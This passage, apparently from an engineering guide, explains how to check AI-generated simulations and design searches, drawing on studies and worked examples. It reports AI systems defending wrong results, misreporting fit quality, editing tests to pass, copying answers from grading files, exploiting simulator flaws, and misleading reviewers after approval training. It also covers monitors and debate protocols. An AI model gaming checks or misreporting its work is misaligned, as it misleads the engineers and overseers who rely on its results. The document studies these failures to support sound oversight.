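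Files from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna matched the expert reference less closely after the verifier's report than after the models' own checks. The report helped GPT-6 Sol and one of the smaller Qwen models. GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the verifier correctly reported a disagreement with the specification, but the specification was wrong, and the model changed its code to match. This never happened when GPT-5.4 mini checked its own file. If an AI had written "rigid ends" into the beam's specification, the same kind of feedback could make it replace correct supports with wrong ones.

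Running the repaired files wouldn't have revealed the damage. GPT-5.4's files were less faithful to the reference after the verifier's report than after the model's own check, yet more of them ran (143 compared with 138).

The team then corrected the specifications in three steps. The report's advantage over the self-check grew at every step, and once the specifications were right, all three models that had done worse did better with the report than with the self-check. A person should therefore approve the specification before an AI uses it to repair anything. For the beam, this means checking one line about the supports.

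### Convincing explanations of wrong results

Asking the AI to explain a suspicious result can make matters worse. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with a background in electrical engineering and no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene growth, in which methane flows over hot copper and leaves a layer of carbon on it.

In one version of Claude's simulation, carbon covered 98.5 per cent of the copper within half a second. When the researcher questioned this, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas arrives. When challenged twice more, Claude gave further arguments for the same conclusion. The error came from an inverted formula for gas density.

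A short calculation would have raised the alarm. The copper has room for 6.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> moles of carbon per square metre. The study's expected deposition rate is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> kilograms of methane per square metre per second, or 6.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> moles. Covering the surface should therefore take around

6.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> / 6.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> ≈ 90 seconds,

which is about 180 times as long as in the simulation.

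GPT made a different error by setting the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres a second. The mistake survived 13 further prompts because the check at that stage looked at the pattern of the flow and ignored its absolute speed. The correct figure follows from the gas supply of 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute at standard conditions, the reactor's pressure of 106.6 pascals, the inlet temperature of 300 kelvin and the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres:

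100.5 × (101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273) / 5.07 ≈ 20,700 cm/min, or 3.45 m/s.

Both assistants also left density out of the equation for how methane moves along the tube. The gas expands about fourfold as it heats up, and without density this expansion looks like methane being used up. In the worst case, 73 per cent of the methane appeared to vanish, in a pattern that resembled real chemistry. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because the methane should then stay evenly spread.

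The study follows one researcher working on one problem, and the same researcher classified the failures. It shows that language models can defend wrong results in this way, but gives little idea of how often they do.

### Mesh, time step and a solved case

Once the equations are right, the next question is how accurately the program solves them. A simulation typically divides an object into small elements, and its answer should settle towards one value as the elements shrink. Suppose the AI's beam sags by 1.80 millimetres on a coarse mesh, 1.95 with elements half as long and 1.9875 with elements half as long again. The successive changes are 0.15 and 0.0375, so each is a quarter of the one before. If this pattern continues, all the remaining changes add up to a third of the last one:

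1.9875 + 0.0375/3 = 2.0 mm

The AI's simulation passes this check because 2.0 millimetres is the right answer for a beam with rigid ends. If the changes didn't shrink as the mesh got finer, the mesh might still be too coarse, or there might be no finite answer. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, for example, the calculated stress keeps rising, so the reviewer needs to know the corner's real radius.

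The time step needs the same test. Taverniers and colleagues raised the first time step in a carbon-storage simulation from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and switched off a setting that keeps the solver stable. The simulation finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original's by up to 8.6 per cent.

Engineers can test a simulation program on a problem whose exact solution is known independently of the program. Taverniers and colleagues ran their simulator on a layer of wet soil under load, for which Karl Terzaghi's theory of consolidation gives an exact solution. With 80 elements and time steps of at most a sixteenth of a second, the largest errors were about 0.3 per cent for water pressure and 1.1 per cent for displacement. Refining the mesh and the time step reduced the largest errors, as it should.

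The solved case has to match the problem's geometry. For their flow stage, Chiang and He required gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice the inlet speed. That is right for smooth flow in a round tube, but they describe their model as a flat two-dimensional section, for which the factor is 1.5. The test also can't catch a wrong inlet speed, because either ratio would still hold at 14.6 metres a second.

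### Simulations fitted to measurements

If the device already exists, its measurements provide a check from outside the simulation. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave AI agents descriptions and recordings of physical devices. The agents had to build models in Modelica, a language for assembling simulations from components such as springs, coils and motors. On four simulated devices the instructions stated the noise in the measurements but no pass mark. The researchers accepted a model if its typical error was at most √2, or about 1.4, times the noise. If the noise is σ and the model's own error is b, the expected squared difference from the measurements is

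σ² + b²,

so this limit accepts a model whose own error is no larger than the noise.

Nine of the 16 language models reached this accuracy at least once. These nine failed in 58 of their 138 runs. In 39 of the failed runs, the agent delivered a fitted model that missed the limit even on the data used to fit it, with a median error of 3.6 times the noise. The agents had the numbers they needed to notice this. In 23 of these 39 runs, the agent reported the excess error or a limitation of the fitted model but delivered it anyway. In ten others, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although its own figures showed otherwise.

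Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of task and model that had often failed in this way, this time stating the limit in the instructions. Thirteen of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original wording. An engineer should therefore state the required accuracy in the request, then divide the reported error by the noise to check that the result meets it.

But a model can fit the data well and still get the physics wrong. One agent's model of an electric drive matched every recording to within 1.03 times the noise, and also passed when tested on five recordings that no agent had seen. Yet over 20 seconds the simulated motor delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, more than the 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy it took in.

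More recordings of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. If i is the motor's current and ω its speed, the current follows

L × (rate of change of i) = U − Ri − kω,

where U is the voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and k a constant of the motor. Multiplying L, U, R and k by the same number leaves the current unchanged, so measurements of current and speed can't fix their values. In a real motor of this type, k also sets how much torque each ampere produces. The agent had fitted the two constants separately and got 0.614 and 1.158. An energy balance exposes the mistake at once.

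### Why agents' own tests miss errors

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* examines why agents submit wrong simulation code after testing it themselves. The study gave them 17 finite element tasks, which involve dividing a structure into small elements and calculating how it responds. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers had language models classify the 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation:

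- In 73.1 per cent the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh.
- In 70.3 per cent the agent relied on generic consistency checks, such as whether a matrix was symmetrical.
- In 28.5 per cent the tests shared an error with the code. One agent misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results.
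- In 12.0 per cent the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate a wrong answer.

A submission could fall into several categories. The three AI judges chose identical categories for only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth judge settled the rest. The study didn't analyze successful submissions in the same way, and their tests may have been just as weak. The percentages therefore describe the failures but can't show how much improving the tests would help.

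The researchers also tried having a separate agent do the testing. The tester received the specification and a compiled program, but couldn't see the source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its own tests, ran them on every new version and decided when the program was ready.

In one task, the coder's first program matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to about 11 decimal places. The tester then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of 15 tests. After a correction, the tester shifted the whole boundary sideways, which should have moved every interior point by the same amount. It didn't, because the code contained a wrong derivative. The uniform deformation was too simple a test to reveal either fault. The third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

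Consistency in the study is the estimated chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. It was 77.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 working alone in the same basic set-up, 88.8 per cent with GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, and 84.7 per cent with those roles reversed. The whole gain can't be attributed to the separate tester, because the models also differed. Astra had scored 68.8 per cent and Fable 79.4 per cent when writing code in one go without running it. Neither model was tested alone with the ability to run and revise its code, a comparison that would isolate the tester's contribution.

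### How independent is a second result?

Giving the work to someone else doesn't remove every shared error. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a missile-defence system. Over a million test cases, most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and as many as eight failed together on some of them. That was about ten times as many joint failures as there would have been if the programs had failed independently, because people working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

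The effect on a reviewer's confidence can be large. Let w be the chance that each of two results is wrong, and s the chance that both are wrong. If two wrong results always match, the chance that an answer is wrong even though both results agree is

s / (1 − 2w + 2s).

If w is 10 per cent and the errors are independent, s is 1 per cent and the formula gives 1.2 per cent. If half of each result's errors are shared, s is 5 per cent and the formula gives 5.6 per cent, so agreement removes less than half of the original 10 per cent risk.

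AI models from different companies can share errors too. In one of Frochte and Schmidt's tasks, eight runs with models from four vendors estimated the mass of a sled with errors of 2.47 to 2.64 per cent. Two runs agreed to four significant figures, although one model was about 60 times the size of the other. All eight had joined the recorded force values with straight lines, which turned sudden steps into ramps and delayed them. On the drive task, accepted models from three vendors agreed to within 1 per cent on a constant friction torque, but the friction in the reference device rises with speed. A reviewer who took a vote among these models could easily have chosen a wrong answer.

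Disagreement is more useful, and there is a cheap way to look for it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read an answer and measure how unlikely it finds each word or part of a word. If p₁ to p<sub>T</sub> are the probabilities it gives to the T pieces, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>T</sub>)<sup>−1/T</sup>.

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of about 1.2. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the score is about 5.2, which suggests the answer needs a closer look.

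On a broad multiple-choice exam, this score ranked a wrong answer above a right one 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59 per cent for the first model's own uncertainty and 50 per cent for guessing. On some factual questions, though, the first model's uncertainty predicted errors better. The models were small and the questions weren't about engineering, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the method would find a faulty simulation. Having the second model produce its own answer detects errors better but takes ten to a hundred times as much computing.

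In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's work, an agent produced a full second solution by rebuilding a model of a robotic welding workshop from a published study, using two different simulation programs. Comparing the agent's models with the expert's original exposed an error in the original. Once that was corrected, the agent's models agreed with the expert's to within 1 per cent. The agreement between the agent's two models was weaker evidence, because one agent had built both from the same description.

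How much a second result adds therefore depends on what it has in common with the first.

| How to get a second result | Errors it can reveal | Errors both results may share |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same AI again | Occasional slips | The AI's usual misreadings |
| Ask an AI from another vendor | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Ambiguities in the request; common shortcuts, such as turning steps into ramps |
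| Run the same equations in another program | Software bugs | Wrong equations, supports or loads |
| Use another method, such as a hand formula | Faults in the mesh, solver or set-up | Wrong input data |
| Give another team the original drawings and data | Misreadings of the drawings | Errors in the drawings; mistakes many engineers make |

The second team should work from the original documents and finish before it sees the AI's answer. Engineers who receive the AI's model of the beam, with its rigid ends, will probably confirm its sag of 2.0 millimetres. If they start from the drawings of the brackets instead, they can get 10.0 millimetres from the second formula in a few minutes.

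## When the AI is trained or searches against the checks

An engineer who works from the drawings of the brackets can catch the AI's mistake about the beam because the mistake arose independently of how anyone would check it. This changes when an AI tries thousands of designs and keeps whichever one passes a check, or when developers train it on the check's results. Both processes favour designs that pass, whether or not they are right. The result is often *reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. The reward is the score that the search or training is meant to increase.

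### How search multiplies false passes

Suppose a check accepts a wrong design with a probability of only 0.001 and accepts every right one. For a single design this is an excellent check, since a pass raises even odds to 99.9 per cent. But if an AI generates N wrong designs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>N</sup>,

which is 63 per cent for 1,000 designs and over 99 per cent for 5,000.

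The search may also find right designs, but these can be rarer than false passes. If 2 candidates in 10,000 are right and 10 are wrong but pass, the first accepted design is right only one time in six. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then a search through N candidates ends with a right design with probability

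(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>].

Here a is 0.0002 and s is 0.0012. The formula gives 12 per cent for 1,000 candidates and 17 per cent for 10,000, and further searching cannot raise it above one in six. There is an 86 per cent chance that the 10,000 candidates include a right design, but the check doesn't separate it from the false passes. Iyengar reports a similar gap for a small language model on a set of mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of the problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time.

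The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that the search picks any accepted one. Most design programs instead steer towards high scores and keep the highest, so the reliability of the result depends on how many of the very best scores are genuine. Suppose real brackets can be at most 10 per cent lighter than the current one, but a simulator fault makes some look 50 per cent lighter. The program will choose one of those if it finds one, however rare the fault is.

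Adding similar checks doesn't help much. In one of Iyengar's data sets, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that machine-checked proofs are the exception, because more searching doesn't produce false passes.

### What training adds

A search leaves the AI unchanged, but in reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's successful attempts and adjust the model to make similar attempts more likely. If a shortcut passes the check, the model learns it and may use it on later tasks. A reviewer who then sees only one answer has no count of failed candidates that could reveal the problem.

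*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with a puzzle about trains. The model gets a set of trains, each labelled as eastbound or not, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak check tests only whether the answer labels those trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passes. A stronger check renames all the trains and cars first, so a real rule still passes but the list fails. This check relies on a metamorphic relation, like those that can test a heat exchanger program.

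The team trained two copies of the same model, one with each check. The copy trained on the weak check increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the other copy hardly ever did. Commercial models also used this shortcut, and used it more often when given more computing. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, but the training experiment shows that a weak check can cause the behaviour by itself.

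### Solar panels that floated in mid-air

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a design search that repeatedly exploited its simulator. Flat solar panels make poor use of sunlight when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, a flat panel catches only about a third of the direct light it would catch facing the sun. A 2012 study therefore proposed arranging panels in three-dimensional structures.

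The team, from Google and Harvard, had a coding agent called Antigravity reproduce the 2012 calculations and correct small errors in the code. A second system, ERA, then searched for better structures by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that builds them from triangular panels. A simulator traced the sunlight at six-minute intervals from sunrise to sunset, and each structure's score was its total energy for the day.

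The first search found structures about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung unsupported about 10 metres up, letting light pass underneath. The score did not require panels to be supported. Antigravity identified the problem and wrote a fix. The fix starts from the panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds every panel that shares a corner with one already included. It then heavily penalises any structure with panels left over.

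ERA also placed panels outside the permitted box, where the other panels did not shade them. The repaired scoring program gives zero to any structure with a point outside the box.

Once the panels had to be connected, ERA found high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator has limited numerical precision and missed solid surfaces separated by such tiny gaps, so panels let light through without casting a shadow, and several panels collected the same light. The team added a penalty for overlaps. The study does not report how these designs scored before that change.

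The team noticed these exploits because Antigravity and a human expert examined the best designs after each search. They then patched the simulator or the scoring program and started a new search. The floating panels were a validation failure, because the specification left out supports and even a perfect simulator would have scored the panels highly. The slivers were a verification failure, because the simulator miscalculated the light.

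After the repairs, the scores were much lower:

| Structure | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Daily energy, relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| High table, found by ERA | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, from the 2012 study | 5 | 2.24 |
| Cavity with a central fin, found by ERA | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle, found by ERA | 20 | 2.29 |

ERA's best design beats the human-designed cube by 2.9 per cent, which is so small a margin that one more simulator flaw could explain it. Brenner and colleagues report no test with a second simulator or a physical model. The high table is more impressive because it uses 40 per cent less panel area than the cube and collects 89 per cent as much energy.

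The paper's figures for size and power are also inconsistent. It describes a base 20 metres square, and a flat panel that size would peak at about 40 kilowatts by the paper's own formulas. The results table gives 0.12 watts, which fits a model about 35 millimetres wide. The ratios above should be the same at either size.

The score also covers only direct sunlight on 21 June. Some of the waffle's walls tilt 19 degrees to the south, which matches the noon sun's angle from overhead in Boston on that date. In late December that angle is about 66 degrees. ERA designed for this score, but someone who wants electricity all year needs a different one.

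### Why measured rates of reward hacking differ

Rates of exploitation measured in 2026 range from zero to more than a third of attempts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or a concrete building, and found a low rate, with attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent). The agents had little opportunity to succeed because they never saw the final test cases, and an isolated program scored their work with its own clean copy of the checking code. No attempt to tamper with the scoring raised a score.

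Thaman's tests gave models more opportunities to cheat, because the grading files were stored beside the task files, as they are in many public benchmarks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but it found a file containing the answers and copied them. Thirteen models exploited such weaknesses in 6.5 per cent of runs on average. Restricting file access and tightening the checks cut this to 0.8 per cent without significantly reducing the share of tasks solved.

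Exploit rates also vary with training and task difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tests in 0.6 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Both started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. That training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. All 13 models exploited the tests more often on harder versions of the tasks, including two Claude models that had shown no exploits on the standard versions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) likewise found that nearly every model tested tried to recover an existing answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

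The highest rate comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which the Qwen Team trained a model by rewarding software repairs that passed a set of tests. A monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original repair online, in 37.8 per cent of the trained model's attempts. When the team also penalised flagged behaviour, the rate fell to 1.3 per cent, and the share of problems solved without a flag rose from 40 to 61 per cent. But the team used the same monitor to penalise the behaviour and to measure it, so the model may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team reduced this risk by inspecting samples throughout training and adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

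The rate also depends on what counts as hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first suspicious step, such as reading a solution file, scores about 0.3, while a deliberate bypass in the finished work scores at least 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.85 could greatly lower the reported rate.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much better a program does on tests the agent could see than on hidden tests of the same requirements. OWE-Bench looks much worse by this measure, since its models scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they were given. Deliberate exploits occurred in 1.3 per cent of trials, too few to explain a gap that large. Most of the programs fitted the given cases too closely, which is still a false pass for the engineer who relies on them.

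A short test can also miss the behaviour. In the games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several rounds before they found a shortcut, and then almost always used it again.

### Training on human approval

A person can be the check as well. Developers often train language models on human ratings, usually through a *reward model*, a second model that predicts what people would approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. Reviewers also accepted more of the wrong ones:

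| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programming, the reward was for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because reviewers tended to write simple tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer wrote.

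Later work weakened the question-answering result. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. With full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

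This re-examination also has limits: it reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. When the critics cut the passages again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed low but the reward hacking didn't return, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. The programming experiment also cut some texts, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of its effect. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argued that such cuts are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to read it.

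*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common in a test about marketplace products. Together, these studies suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when the people or models giving it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as when an engineer rates an AI's stress calculations without seeing the drawings.

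### Which checks to hold back

Engineers can improve an AI's average answer by including plausibility conditions and outlier filters in the reward. An AI that loses points for breaking an energy balance will propose fewer designs that break it. The renaming check for the train puzzles and the Qwen Team's monitor both improved the models trained on them. But once a check is part of the reward, passing it is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

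A *held-out check* is one that the AI was neither trained on nor allowed to search against. In the search whose first accepted design is right one time in six, suppose that design goes through a further check that passes 98 per cent of right designs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. A pass raises the probability that the design is right from 17 to 66 per cent. If the AI has trained on this check and 95 per cent of its wrong designs now pass, a pass leaves the probability at about 17 per cent.

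In OWE-Bench, the AI can see some test cases but not others. Choosing the best of eight attempts by its score on the visible cases raised the score on the hidden cases by 6.4 points on average, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. The visible score therefore helped identify the better attempts, but it didn't reliably show whether an attempt was good enough. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. In a task on diagnosing bearing faults from vibration, every submission scored perfectly on the data provided but did far worse on machines it hadn't seen.

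Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two finished tasks and told some of them to validate every change against the same cases. Those agents scored no better than agents without this instruction.

It therefore makes sense to reward the AI for meeting easy-to-check conditions that every usable design needs, such as having supports and fitting in the box, and to hold back some of the checks that best distinguish right designs from wrong ones. A held-out check should still test only what the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues meet this requirement by combining features that the visible tests cover separately. For a bridge joint, the reviewer could show the AI separate load cases for wind, traffic and cold, and hold back cases that combine all three.

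Withholding checks from the AI gives it less guidance, so it may produce designs that fail late. Withheld checks also become less informative with use. If an engineer tells the AI why its design failed and asks for another, the AI is now searching against that check.

### Rules for running a search

An engineer can limit most of these problems by controlling how the AI searches and keeping a record of it.

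- Limit the number of tries. If a wrong design passes with probability 0.001, 51 tries keep the chance of a false pass to about 5 per cent even when the AI can't produce a right design at all. More search is no remedy for weak tests. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden tests persisted as the search went on, and the worst cases often grew worse.
- Log every rejected candidate, including those from abandoned runs. A design that passed on the third try deserves more trust than one that passed on the 3,000th. Near misses can also show what the AI is exploiting, such as panels that get thinner with every round.
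- Keep the checking program and its test cases where the AI can't read or change them.
- Rotate the checks. The reviewer can draw new load cases for each round and keep at least one set for the final decision.
- Re-score the winners with a costlier model, as the designers of the gravitational wave detectors did, and look at them. The costlier model must not share the cheap one's flaw. For the solar structures, more frequent time steps would still have let light through the slivers, so the reviewer would need a program that finds where light meets a panel in a different way.

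## Using AI critics, debate and questioning to help the reviewer

Engineers who inspect the winning designs after a search may still miss what is wrong with them. Other AI models can help, and scalable oversight methods organise that help so that a person has to judge only small, specific points instead of the whole design.

Suppose an AI designs a steel platform for a factory, with 100 bolted connections, and claims that every connection is strong enough. Connection 37 is too weak. It can carry 60 kilonewtons but will have to carry 65, because the AI calculated a load of 45 and overlooked a hoist that will hang from the platform and add another 20. The hoist appears only on the mechanical drawings.

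### Splitting the review into parts

In *decomposition*, the reviewer breaks the claim into smaller ones until a person can judge each one, then combines the verdicts. For the platform, one person could check whether the list of loads is complete, and another whether the forces at the connections follow from those loads. Others could check whether each connection can withstand the force on it.

Whoever checks connection 37 will compare the listed load of 45 with the strength of 60 and approve it. The mistake is in the list of loads, and only someone who compares that list with the mechanical drawings will find it. If nobody is assigned to make that comparison, every part will pass its check even though the platform is unsafe.

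The overall verdict can be poor even when every step of an argument is checked separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

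*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two more problems in AI safety research that also arise in engineering. Some of the parts still need judgements on which experts disagree, such as how often operators will overload the hoist. The verdicts may also depend on a shared assumption. A hundred approvals of connection strength provide less evidence than they seem to, because they all rely on one list of loads.

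### Critics and debates

An AI critic reads a design and points out specific faults. A reviewer can check a criticism in a few minutes if it is as specific as "The mechanical drawings show a hoist that is missing from the loads, so connection 37 will carry 65 kilonewtons." A vague criticism, such as "The connections may be undersized", doesn't tell the reviewer what to check. Earlier studies found that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics also report problems that don't exist.

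In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The model that produced the design might tell the critic that the hoist never runs while the machinery is on the platform. The critic might then cite a maintenance procedure that uses the hoist to lift parts of that machinery. The judge then has to read one procedure instead of reviewing 100 connections.

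Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label answers as right or wrong. Developers could use such labels in training. A stronger model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles with known answers, then argued for its solution, either alone or with a critic that ran on the same model and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments.

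The team scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
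|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes in the last two are too small to distinguish from chance.

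Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In all five pairings, either both conditions held or both failed, so the study can't show whether one of them would be enough. An engineer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic, by running it on old designs with known faults and seeing whether the reviewer checks its objections.

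Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A design reviewer could therefore get one independent critique and check whatever it points out. This takes little effort, but the evidence comes from AI judges and from tasks with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the benefit carries over to experimental design and other work that a program cannot mark.

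### When no side is honest, or the argument is too long

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the right answer. Two copies of one model can share an error, so both may miss the hoist and debate the grade of the bolts instead.

Their own protocol doesn't require a truthful model. The reviewer saves the state of a single model and restores it before each question, so the model can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In one experiment, the checking program queried an image classifier about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million queries.

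The protocol works only for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers change. For example, "Most of the connections have spare strength" is robust if 90 of the 100 do. But many safety claims have the form "Every connection is strong enough", which isn't robust because one wrong answer about connection 37 makes an unsafe platform look safe.

A debater can present an argument with so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. If one step in a 500-step calculation is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. The opponent may know from its own calculation that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the wrong step. Newer forms of debate are designed to reduce this problem. A reviewer can also reject an argument that is too long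 to check and ask for a design with a simpler justification.

### Questioning one model, with a limit on the error

Reviewers often have only one model to question, and its fluent replies can steer them away from the fault. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which only checks with a known chance of exposing an error count as evidence. For the platform it would work like this:

1. Before questioning the AI, the reviewer writes a complete list of requirements, such as one for each connection.
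2. The reviewer draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the evidence that the design meets it.
3. The reviewer checks this evidence against the original records.
4. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/p.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If time runs out first, the reviewer rejects it.

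The number p is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one check. If a perfectly performed check would pass a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer performs it correctly with probability at least c, then

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

When the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score can't grow on average. Since the score starts at 1, it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, whatever answers the AI gives.

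Right designs get a weaker guarantee. If the AI gives adequate evidence with probability at least a, the reviewer accepts a true claim after n checks with probability at least

(a × c)<sup>n</sup>,

which shrinks with every extra check.

For the platform, a random draw finds a single weak connection one time in 100, so q is 0.99. If the reviewer performs 90 per cent of checks correctly, p is 0.991, and lowering δ to 5 per cent takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a sound platform is then practically zero. Checking all 100 connections twice would be better. It would miss a single weak connection only 1 per cent of the time, provided a mistake on the first check doesn't make one more likely on the second.

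Random checks work much better when one error affects many of them. Suppose an AI claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The reviewer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent. With the same effort, multiplying the matrices directly limits it only to 6.2 per cent, because the reviewer is more likely to slip during the longer task. These figures rest on assumed rates of human error, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

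The guarantee also covers only what is on the list, so the list has to include whether every load has been counted and whether each connection is strong enough.

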